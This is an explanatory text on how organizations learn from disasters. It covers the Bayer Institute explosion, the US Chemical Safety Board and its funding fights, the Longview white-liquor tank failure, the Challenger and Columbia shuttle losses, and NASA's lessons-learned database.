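Union Carbide sold the Institute plant in 1986, and by 2008 it belonged to Bayer CropScience. It was the only place in the United States that still stored large quantities of MIC. One of its units made the insecticide methomyl and fed the residue, which still contained some methomyl, into a vessel called the residue treater. If operators added the residue gradually to hot solvent, the methomyl broke down safely as it arrived. If the solvent was missing or too cold, methomyl could build up and then decompose all at once. An automatic safety interlock was supposed to keep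 the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot enough.

The minimum temperature was 135°C, but operators told the CSB that the heater reached only about 130°C. Some therefore routinely overrode the interlock and let the reaction supply the last few degrees. On August 28, 2008, a crew was restarting the unit after a long shutdown, with a new control system and several equipment faults. They overrode the interlock as usual, but this time nobody had filled the vessel with solvent, and the faults had made the incoming mixture much richer in methomyl. The vessel exploded and fatally injured two employees who had gone to find out why its pressure was rising.

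A steel blanket around a 6,700-gallon MIC tank protected it from debris and hours of fire. The main stock of MIC was underground. The plant had taken the danger seriously in these respects. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) says that the blanket would probably have saved the tank even from a direct hit by the vessel. But a hit near the top of the frame could have pushed the frame into an MIC pipe and released the gas.

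The equipment that sampled the air for MIC at 16 points had also malfunctioned in May and stopped recording two weeks before the explosion. The review before the restart did not list it among the equipment that had to be working. Emergency staff assumed that it was working and took the lack of any detection as evidence that no MIC had escaped or that the fire had consumed it. The company had kept running a dangerous process with safety equipment out of service, as had happened at Bhopal.

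The plant had also failed to apply a lesson from its own earlier accident. In 1993, under a previous owner, an explosion in the same unit killed a worker. Investigators recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks, including temporary bypasses during startup. Fifteen years later, supervisors were leaving their passwords logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems. Bayer had meanwhile reduced the technical staff and put self-directed teams in charge, and the CSB found that managers were too far removed to know that operators seldom used the written procedures. In its press release, however, the CSB said that managers knew of earlier bypasses.

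Despite the right-to-know law, the county did not know what was burning. For about an hour Bayer withheld information that emergency services urgently wanted, until officials told some 40,000 residents to stay indoors as a precaution. Bayer then claimed that a transport security law barred the CSB from publishing many of its documents. The company's president later admitted to Congress that Bayer had done this partly to prevent a public debate about MIC, and Congress changed the law in 2009 to stop such claims.

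One plant cannot show how well a whole industry remembers. Institute had better equipment than Bhopal, and no large release of MIC followed the explosion. But it had lost the discipline to keep its safeguards working, which is harder to preserve than a steel blanket because people have to renew it every day.

Bayer did not rebuild the methomyl unit, and it spent more than $25 million on changes, including a large cut in its stock of MIC. In January 2011 it announced that it would stop making, using and storing the chemical. The CSB's chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, understood that Bayer had made the decision for business reasons. Many residents of the valley had been pressing the plant's successive owners to reduce or eliminate MIC since Bhopal.

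## The US Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the explosion at Institute, investigates chemical accidents roughly as the NTSB investigates transport accidents, with about a tenth of the budget. President Trump has proposed six times to close it, and its five-member board has not been full since 2011. In 2026 the CSB was investigating the deaths of 11 workers at a paper mill while Congress decided whether to keep funding the agency.

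### A small board with no power to punish

Congress authorized the board in 1990, partly because of Bhopal, but the board did not start work until 1998. It cannot write regulations or fine anyone. *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025), from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reports the Senate's reasons for this design. One was that a regulator may overlook flaws in its own rules, which is also a risk in transport. The Senate also noted that agencies that both regulate and investigate tended to look for broken rules and neglect causes for which they could not punish anyone.

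The president and the Senate fill the board's five seats as they do the NTSB's. The members oversee fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million a year. Companies must report deaths and releases of certain chemicals to the federal government, and the board chooses its cases from those reports. Catherine Sandoval, a member from 2023 to 2025, says in Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* that companies report about eight incidents a month and that the board can investigate only a few of them. It prioritizes accidents that killed the most people or matter to the most companies.

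In *Refinery fires, other chemical disasters may no longer get safety investigations*, Steenstra, O'Brien and Batterman count 102 in-depth investigations since 1998, about four a year. If Sandoval's figure is typical, the board investigates about one in 24 reported incidents in depth. AIHA gives a total of nearly 180 incidents, which presumably includes shorter inquiries. On either count, a near-miss is unlikely to be selected unless it is spectacular.

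For a major accident, the board may send about 20 people to examine the site and interview workers. Reviewers inside and outside the agency then check the draft report, and the board members vote on it. Most investigations take six to 18 months.

### What the board added at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid overflowed into a drum whose stack opened to the air instead of leading to a flare. The liquid spouted from the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which caught fire. All the dead were in or near trailers that BP had placed nearby for contractors.

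The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined BP more than $21 million that September for some 300 violations. The CSB's report, which was not finished until March 2007, covered much more. A faulty gauge had showed the operators that the level in the tower was falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm had failed. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP had cut spending at the refinery, and its managers took a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe, although the number of slips and falls is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

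The board also criticized OSHA. In 1992 the agency had cited the refinery, then under another owner, for a similar drum that vented to the air, but it dropped the citation in a settlement. It had also made few thorough inspections of refineries. OSHA had no reason to emphasize either point in a case against BP, which was the weakness the Senate had described.

A fine on BP could not make other companies move their trailers. The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, for guidance on keeping trailers away from dangerous equipment, and the institute published it in 2007. But the CSB can only record that a company has ignored its recommendations, whereas OSHA can seek penalties. OSHA went back to Texas City and in 2009 proposed another $87 million in penalties, mostly because BP had not made repairs it had agreed to make.

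BP had another fatal fire in 2022, at an Ohio refinery it had owned jointly with Husky Energy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025), OSHA proposed penalties of more than $156,000, while the CSB recommended that refineries adopt policies for managing overflows. Overflowing liquid had also started the disaster at Texas City, and BP had a thorough account of that accident, but this did not prevent the Ohio fire.

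Sometimes an enforcement agency has no case to bring. In March 2019 a fire at a petroleum storage terminal in Deer Park, Texas, burned 15 tanks over three days. Steenstra and colleagues report that OSHA took no further action once it found that no workers had been hurt. The CSB recommended gas detectors and remotely operated shutoff valves, both of which ICI had installed after its propylene fire in 1956. The CSB also asked the industry to space tanks farther apart so that fire would be less likely to spread between them. By late 2025 the terminal's owner was reportedly working on the detectors and valves, and the industry was still considering the spacing.

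### Reports, recommendations and animations

The CSB publishes its reports in full and tracks its recommendations much as the NTSB does. An archived copy of its *Board Members* page from January 2017 lists 788 recommendations, of which 599 (76 percent) were closed and 189 were open. As at the NTSB, a recommendation can be closed without being carried out. Steenstra and colleagues write that companies adopt the vast majority of recommendations, but that the company adopting them is usually the one that had the accident. A few recommendations become standards for a whole industry. If chemical plants resemble Madsen's coal mines, these few may save more lives than all the rest, because many more plants have to follow them.

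The board is best known to the public for videos that reconstruct accidents in computer animation, with a narrator explaining each step. A video released on November 12, 2026, deals with shutting off process equipment remotely, the subject of the board's advice at Deer Park. Its website also offers a process safety training application, so the board clearly intends its cases to be used in training. It is harder to tell what the videos achieve there because, unlike recommendations, they have no addressee or status, and the board's records don't show whether a plant changed a procedure after showing one.

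Courtney Malveaux, a lawyer who advises companies on workplace safety, told Bloomberg Government that companies of all sizes rely heavily on the board's recommendations and that its findings shape their compliance procedures. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing quoted Trish Kerin, who directed the Institution of Chemical Engineers' safety center in Australia, as saying that "the rest of the world is jealous of the CSB". Both are informed opinions and don't measure how many accidents the board has prevented.

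### Empty seats and unfinished reports

A CSB investigation leaves no public record until the board approves its report. From May 2020 to February 2022 the board had a single member, Katherine Lemos, according to AIHA's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Gains Two New Members* (2022). Lemos maintained that the board could legally act as a "quorum of one", as Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with 'quorum of one,' adds staff* reports. In *Understaffed Chemical Safety Board Ripe for Revamp as Probes Lag*, PEER, a nonprofit that had sued the CSB to make it collect reports of chemical releases, describes a backlog of more than a dozen open investigations and staff taking on management duties. Some of the unfinished cases dated from 2016. Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson joined the board in 2022, and in December 2023 it announced that it had cleared the backlog.

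Owens and Johnson have been the only members since Sandoval left in July 2025. AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026) summarizes a warning from the inspector general who oversees the agency that two members can do business only if they agree, since a tie means no action. One member could still approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations, a stricter view than Lemos took in 2020. A government could therefore silence the board without abolishing it by leaving seats empty until the remaining terms run out.

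So far the two have kept the work going. In August 2026 the board issued its final report on an explosion a year earlier at U.S. Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania.

### Six attempts at closure

Trump proposed closing the CSB in every budget of his first term, but Congress funded it each time. In 2025 he asked for $844,000 to close the agency by September 2026. The House Appropriations Committee proposed about $8.2 million instead, a little over half the usual budget.

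In October 2025, before Congress settled the matter, an explosion and fire struck Chevron's refinery in El Segundo, California. Steenstra and colleagues report that the CSB would not investigate because the federal government was shut down and the agency lacked funding. Witnesses' memories fade and companies repair or scrap damaged equipment, so an investigation funded later may miss what a prompt one would have found.

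In January 2026 Trump signed a law giving the board $14 million for the fiscal year, $400,000 less than the year before. King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicted that the board could continue most of its work. On April 3, ten weeks after the signing, the White House again requested no money for the board for the following year, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. A House bill again proposed about $8 million, and the Appropriations Committee was due to debate it on June 3.

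### The tank at Longview

On May 26, 2026, a storage tank burst at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The tank released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor at around 200°F. White liquor is a caustic liquid that breaks down wood chips into pulp. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), an interim report from August, explains how the deaths happened.

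The mill's previous owner, Weyerhaeuser, built the tank in 1987 in a courtyard between buildings that housed workshops, break rooms and locker rooms. The tank had no wall or basin around it to hold a spill. An engineer who worked on the installation told investigators that Weyerhaeuser chose the courtyard because "that was the available area". The mill repaired the tank's steel shell at least five times, most recently in 2017, the year after Nippon Dynawave took over.

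In July 2025 an inspection contractor measured the shell and found that much of its lower part was thinner than the calculated safe minimum. The contractor described the tank as "[n]ot fit for continued service" without repairs and warned of a high likelihood of failure. Nippon Dynawave had the same contractor measure the shell again in October and February, with similar results. The company did not repair the tank, inspect it from the inside, take it out of use or lower its liquid level.

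Early on May 26 a fault elsewhere in the mill stopped the flow of white liquor out of the tank, but more kept coming in. By 6:22 a.m. the tank was about 90 percent full. The day shift arrived around 7 a.m. and gathered in the workshops for its morning meetings. The tank failed at about 7:09. The wave of white liquor broke down roll-up doors and a wall, and killed all eight people in one workshop, two of the eight people in another, and an operator in the courtyard. The radio call to the mill's volunteer first-aid team did not mention white liquor. One volunteer mistook a pool of it for water, waded in to reach a colleague, and suffered serious burns.

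Nippon Dynawave had three recent written warnings about the Longview tank, so the case resembles the London Underground's escalator fires, where people knew the lesson but did not act on it. PaperAge's *CSB Says White Liquor Tank at Nippon Dynawave Mill Needed Repair* (2026) quotes Mark Wingard, one of the board's supervisors, saying that the investigation is examining why the tank stayed in service without repairs or a reduced load.

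### Whether other agencies could do the work

The White House budget office gives two reasons for closing the CSB. It calls the board "an unconstitutional independent agency" that violates the president's right to oversee the executive branch (Dake, 2026, *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight*). It also considers the board redundant because the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA already have the relevant authority. According to a closure plan published in 2025, the board recommends policies it has no power to create or enforce, and this work belongs in agencies that can issue regulations.

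John Bresland, a former chair of the board, replied in an opinion piece that the other agencies deal with narrower questions, such as pollution and violations of workplace standards. The CSB looks for root causes and publishes recommendations to prevent similar accidents. Closing it, he wrote, would eliminate "the one agency designed to learn the deeper lessons".

Bresland's reply answers the charge of duplication but not the constitutional objection, because the board's usefulness doesn't determine how much control a president must have over it. If control is the problem, Congress could give the president more power over the members and keep the investigations. The complaint that the board's advice is unenforceable is stronger, since the NTSB spent decades asking for positive train control without getting it. Moving the investigators into a regulator might turn some findings into rules sooner,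 but their own agency's lapses would then be among the things they had to investigate, as OSHA's were after Texas City.

The American Chemistry Council, whose members include ExxonMobil and 3M, has lobbied to keep the board, and the safety director of the United Steelworkers union defends it too. Chemical companies have an obvious reason to like an investigator that shares its findings freely and never fines them. But if the board merely repeated other agencies' work, the companies would benefit from Congress closing it, since they would face one fewer inquiry. Their support is therefore some evidence that the board does more than duplicate that work.

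The state's enforcement agency also investigated the Longview accident and finished first. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries announced the results on November 20 in *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026). It found 75 violations and fined the company $9.2 million, the largest workplace safety penalty in the department's history. Forty-three of the violations were for the tank, one for each week that the company kept using it unchanged after the first report. The department is referring the case for possible criminal prosecution.

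The two roles overlap a good deal. The state's investigators interviewed more than 70 witnesses, read more than 40,000 documents and concluded that the physical cause was liquid pressure exceeding the strength of the thinned walls. They found that managers had discussed the options in the industry's standard for worn tanks, which are to repair the tank, hold less in it or retire it. They also looked at other tanks at the mill, and the department opened inspections at the state's two other mills of the same type. Bresland's contrast understates this work, which went well beyond issuing a ticket for a broken rule.

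The department had to finish within 180 days, however, and its main task was to decide whether the company had broken the law. To establish a willful violation, it had to show that managers knew of the danger or were plainly indifferent to it, but it didn't have to show why they chose to do nothing. The CSB is looking at how the company approves large repairs, handles changes and evaluates hazards, which might explain why they made that choice.

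It is also examining the regulations for paper mills. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2026) lists 303 boilers and similar objects covered by its boiler program at Longview, and more than 720 inspections of them in five years. The tank that burst was not pressurized, so the program did not cover it. The state could fault the mill for neglecting the tank, but it is in a poor position to judge whether its own rules should have required an inspection. An outside board can examine that question and send its answer to mills in other states.

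### The board's future after Longview

The CSB opened its investigation the day after the rupture. The following week Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents Longview in the House and sits on the Appropriations Committee, proposed an amendment to restore the board's $14 million. The amendment passed with support from both parties, and the committee approved the whole spending bill on June 3 by 35 to 27. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) confirms that the bill would keep the board's funding level. As with train control after Chatsworth, Congress responded faster to a disaster than it had to the investigators' arguments.

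That bill did not become law before the new fiscal year began on October 1. In September Trump signed a stopgap that funds federal agencies through December 11, 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the spending bill on November 12.

Even with funding, the investigators could finish the Longview report and have nobody in office to approve it. OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026) says the report is due in spring 2027, but Owens's and Johnson's terms both end in February. New members would have to take their seats by then, or the two would have to vote on the report early.

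## From Challenger to Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the shuttle Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. After the first accident, a presidential commission told the agency what had gone wrong with the rocket and with NASA's management. Investigators of the second accident found many of the same management faults. Because NASA ran the shuttle program throughout the 17 years between them, the two accidents show more about one organization's memory than most pairs of accidents can.

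### The seals in the boosters

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers, traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster from steel segments joined end to end. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from hot gas. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to seal the joint by pushing the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. The secondary ring was a backup.

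In a 1977 test, however, the metal parts bent away from each other under pressure, widening the gap. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos for his branch chief to send, one warning that a hot gas leak could be catastrophic, but the commission found no reply to either.

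On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the O-rings at all. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary O-ring might not seal once the joint had bent, and it reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that a single failure could kill the crew. NASA then waived its rule against flying such a part without a backup. Many managers continued to believe that the joint had a backup, and Marshall's problem reports still listed it as having one five weeks after the accident.

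Engineers worked out how much damage a ring could survive instead of redesigning the joint. They predicted that erosion would never exceed 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held, a margin of about 5 percent. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, leaving only the secondary ring to hold back the gas. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until somebody resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row without telling the senior shuttle managers outside Marshall that it existed.

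That December, Thiokol proposed closing the erosion problem in NASA's tracking system, although its engineers had not yet solved it. Marshall wanted old items off the list. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had recommended closure, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

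### The night before the launch

Rubber O-rings stiffen in the cold. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far, and soot got past the primary rings in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol then squeezed O-ring material between metal plates and moved the plates apart to see whether the rubber would stay in contact. It did at 100°F, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, warned his vice president in July 1985 that a joint failure could kill people.

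The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F. On the evening of January 27, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center discussed the cold by telephone. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

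Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerry Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. Lund later testified that the company normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it had tried, without success, to prove that they would fail. The two top shuttle managers, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not hear about the argument before the launch.

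Better evidence was available that night, but the participants compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The Rogers Commission also included the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

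### What the Rogers Commission recommended

The commission reported in June 1986. It asked NASA to redesign the joint without ruling out any option because of cost or schedule, and to test the new joint over the full range of temperatures. It also asked NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support and to stop managers at Marshall from keeping problems to themselves.

The Rogers Commission also recommended a safety office independent of the shuttle program, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency and a head who would report to NASA's administrator. It had noticed that witnesses never mentioned NASA's safety staff, and that nobody had thought to invite them to the call about the cold. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another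 spent a tenth.

NASA had already forgotten some of what it knew about safety before it lost Challenger. Its safety program had been much stronger during the Apollo moon landings. A panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but when its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that did not take over its work. NASA then cut safety staff after declaring the shuttle "operational" in 1982, on the theory that routine flights needed less checking.

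### How foam became a maintenance problem

Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole that let in hot gas on reentry. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the design did not allow for foam debris, but foam may have come off on every mission. This piece came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter, which carried the crew. The ramp had shed foam on about 10 percent of the flights for which NASA had visible evidence.

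Fragile tiles protected much of the orbiter from heat. Even before the first launch, NASA expected to replace some after each flight and budgeted time and money for it. When foam began to damage tiles too, managers treated this as more of the same repair work. They relied on earlier safe landings rather than a thorough analysis of what foam could do. The front edge of the wing was made of carbon panels, not tiles, and NASA had never tested what would happen if bipod foam hit one.

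NASA officially classified foam strikes as "in-family", meaning they fell within its past experience. The agency had introduced this label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but it also gave people a reason to pay less attention to familiar ones.

In October 2002 a large piece of bipod foam hit part of a booster, ten years after the last known loss of foam from there. Managers had classed earlier losses as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one a lower status. They set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

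### The requests for pictures

Engineers across NASA learned of the foam strike on Columbia the day after launch. The piece of foam was larger than any they had dealt with before, and the cameras had not recorded the impact clearly. Engineers at Kennedy asked the Defense Department to photograph the orbiter in space. Shuttle managers canceled the request and apologized to the department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels".

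The Debris Assessment Team also asked for pictures. Managers told the team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" but did not explain how. The team could hardly show that the wing was dangerously damaged without seeing it, so it had to rely on a computer model called Crater, which Boeing's engineers used for an impact 400 times outside its validated limits.

The team described its analysis as uncertain but left out a slide on the need for better pictures. A manager then summarized the findings aloud at a Mission Management Team meeting and omitted the uncertainties. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, had repeatedly described foam as a maintenance issue. She was also due to manage launch integration for the next flight, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. When she asked whether anyone had anything to add, the engineers who still wanted pictures did not speak up.

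### The board's comparison

Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both investigations, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents in a chapter titled "History as Cause". It argued that NASA had already judged O-ring erosion and foam strikes acceptable, so worried engineers had to overturn an official judgment in a few hours or days.

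| | Challenger, 1986 | Columbia, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage outside the design | Hot gas eroded O-rings | Foam hit the orbiter |
| Last major warning | Soot passed two seals at 53°F | Foam hit part of a booster |
| What engineers wanted | No launch below 53°F | Pictures of the wing |
| What they had to show | That launching was unsafe | A "mandatory need" for pictures |
| Safety staff | Nobody invited them | They attended and agreed |
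| What the crew heard | The cold was not a problem | The foam was not a problem |

The accidents also differed. Thiokol's engineers had written increasingly alarmed memos about the seals, but the board found nothing similar about foam. The argument in 1986 lasted one evening, whereas in 2003 engineers at several centers had days to exchange ideas. NASA had also brought safety staff into the meetings, but they depended on the shuttle program they were supposed to check and did not challenge it.

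### Normalization of deviance, or a knowing gamble

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal, in a 1996 book about Challenger. In her account, a part first behaves in a way its design does not allow. Engineers study the damage, conclude that the vehicle can tolerate it, and fly again. That decision becomes a precedent, and they take similar damage on later flights as confirmation of their analysis. When slightly worse damage also does no harm, they widen the range they consider acceptable. No one has to break a rule or decide to take a large risk during this process.

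The process is harder to notice in a large organization because each manager sees only part of the evidence. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. For example, after the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol's analysis of the O-rings filled 18 pages and discussed temperature. The one-page summary that reached NASA's top-level review did not mention temperature.

The rival view is that managers knew they were gambling with the crew's lives. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared their decisions to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, some journalists described the events almost as crimes. There is evidence for this view. NASA's paperwork listed the loss of the crew as a possible result of a failed joint, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers within hours of hearing their objections. Allan McDonald,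 Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, told NASA officials that night that he would not want to defend the launch to a board of inquiry.

The Columbia board rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because a player knows the next shot may be fatal. NASA's response to other faults supports the board. When the agency found wiring malfunctions and cracked parts that it considered deadly, it stopped launching, sometimes for months. Managers willing to gamble for the sake of the schedule would probably have flown with those faults too. William Lucas, Marshall's director, also testified that he would have objected to Challenger's launch if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed it, though he had an obvious reason to say so afterwards.

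Vaughan's account explains the years of erosion and foam strikes better than it explains the night before Challenger's launch. By then the engineers had said plainly that the cold was outside their experience, and Thiokol's managers chose to go ahead without answering that concern. The managers may have believed the risk was small, but they knew their experts disagreed. Feynman is also closer to Vaughan than the board suggests. He complained that after each safe flight people argued that the next one was less risky, which is a fair description of normalization.

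NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) identifies Vaughan as the board chapter's main author, so the chapter is not an independent test of her theory.

### Seventeen years of cuts and deadlines

NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joint and return the shuttle to flight. It also moved management of the program to headquarters in Washington to improve communication, and it created a safety office. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the office never received the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each space flight center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director.

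In the decade before Columbia's last flight, the shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. Part of the money went to the International Space Station. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA cover the station's cost overruns from its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large program. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

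The shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The number of government employees in the program, who oversaw the contractors, fell by 55 percent. Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator from 1992 to 2001, dismissed warnings that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap". The board found that one person held at least three safety positions at once. It was also surprised by how long NASA took to assemble data on trends. Analyzing such data could have exposed the O-ring problem before 1986.

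NASA stopped describing the shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is, but kept planning as though the shuttle could launch on schedule. Managers had set February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the space station, and employees were working evenings and weekends to meet it. Delays over other technical problems had already used up the slack in the schedule.

The shuttle's record made these pressures seem manageable. The shuttle flew 87 missions without a major accident between the return to flight and Columbia's last launch, and in 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. But as with the imaginary valve rule, a clean record could not show that the hazard had gone. Even if each flight had a 1 percent chance of disaster, there would be about a 42 percent chance of 87 successes in a row.

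### Forgotten, half learned or never fixed

The cuts in staff and money fit the theory that NASA forgot Challenger, as does the finding that managers gradually undid many of the changes they had made after 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites research suggesting that organizations put safety first after a public failure but drift back to their old goals as the crisis fades. The drug companies that Haunschild and her colleagues studied drifted in a similar way after serious errors, according to the University of Texas at Austin.

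But NASA had reminders. In 1990 a review led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine predicted that the agency would probably lose another shuttle within several years. In 1999 another review repeated the old warning that the shuttle was not an operational vehicle. People at NASA had these reports and went on as before, so forgetting explains at most part of what happened.

The boosters are the best evidence that NASA learned only a narrow lesson about seals. The agency spent nearly three years correcting the joint, and the redesigned boosters did not cause another disaster on the next 87 missions. It did not reexamine foam damage as rigorously. But NASA also tried to change how it handled warnings, through the "in-family" label, the safety office and the presence of safety staff at meetings. Each of these proved too weak when foam struck Columbia.

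The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of Challenger. The safety office is the clearest evidence for this, because forgetting cannot explain the absence of an authority that NASA had never granted. The timing also supports the conclusion. The board quotes Augustine's committee complaining in 1990, only two years after the return to flight and before most of the budget cuts, that NASA did not respond well enough to valid criticism. The White House and Congress also continued to accept NASA's ambitious plans without funding them adequately.

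The board is inconsistent about this, writing in one chapter that the old practices "had returned" and in another that dangerous parts of the culture had "remained unchanged". Both can be true of different practices. NASA rebuilt some of its oversight and then let it decline, but it never made its safety staff independent of the managers they checked. Of the three explanations, the failure to change the causes explains the most, including why safety staff were present in 2003 but made no difference.

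The board's comparison cannot show how much each pressure on NASA added to the risk. The board studied the agency after it had lost another crew, and many of the same pressures were present on flights that landed safely.

NASA now uses a lesson database, courses and a day of remembrance to help people remember its accidents. These may slow forgetting, but they cannot give a safety engineer the power to stop a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked to the US Navy's submarine safety program as an example of an organization that had kept such authority separate from schedules and budgets.

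## NASA's lesson database and case teaching

NASA set up its Lessons Learned Information System in 1992, six years after it lost Challenger and eleven years before it lost Columbia. The system began on paper and moved online in 1994. It is still the agency's main way of recording lessons from its projects, although auditors concluded in 2002 and again in 2012 that project managers did not routinely use it. NASA also teaches its staff about the accidents through tours of Columbia's wreckage and a yearly day of remembrance. Business schools teach the decision to launch Challenger through an exercise, without telling students what the exercise is about.

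### How a lesson gets into the database

Anyone at NASA can propose a lesson. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) describes what should happen next under rules from 2005. A committee at each NASA center checks the lesson, with a specialist's help if necessary, and adds a recommendation. The center makes sure publishing it would not break export, patent or other legal restrictions. A manager at headquarters then reviews it, and a curator puts it in the database.

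Bell's *Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned* reproduces entry 14801, about a test flight of the Orion capsule in December 2014. The entry has an abstract, a "driving event" that prompted the lesson, the lessons and recommendations. The driving event was the recovery at sea, which took more than seven hours from splashdown until the capsule was secure aboard a Navy ship. One lesson was that the operation was too complicated. Another was that people briefed for the mission had been called away and replaced by others who had not been. The recommendations include studying other recovery methods and compiling lessons in a single document that staff can consult quickly.

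Engineers can search the database or subscribe to topics that interest them. Subscribers receive a notice when the curator adds a matching lesson, but they are unlikely to need it then. Someone facing a problem that another project solved ten years ago still has to think to search the database.

### The audit of 2002

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, which had cost $113 million to develop. Its engines probably shut down too early because the software mistook signals from the unfolding legs for a landing. The designers had not equipped the lander to send data on its condition during the descent. NASA had already learned from the failure of Mars Observer, launched in 1992, that a spacecraft should transmit such data at critical moments.

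Members of Congress asked their auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), whether NASA was applying old lessons. For its report *NASA* (2002), GAO invited all 192 of NASA's program and project managers to complete an online questionnaire in the summer of 2001, and 115 did. NASA's rules required managers to consult its lesson database before major milestones and to contribute significant lessons promptly. But 27 percent of respondents had not heard of the database before the survey. Only 23 percent said they had submitted a lesson in the previous two years, while 43 percent said they had not.

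People who looked for lessons often found nothing useful. Fifty-eight percent of managers said NASA's systems did not let them find the right lesson at the right time, and 53 percent found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. One project official said it took about two weeks to review the whole database, which then held more than 900 lessons. NASA never removed or updated old entries. It counted searches but did not record whether anyone had applied what they found.

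Managers also had little time to contribute lessons, and some feared that admitting a mistake would damage their careers. One manager wrote that "people are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up."

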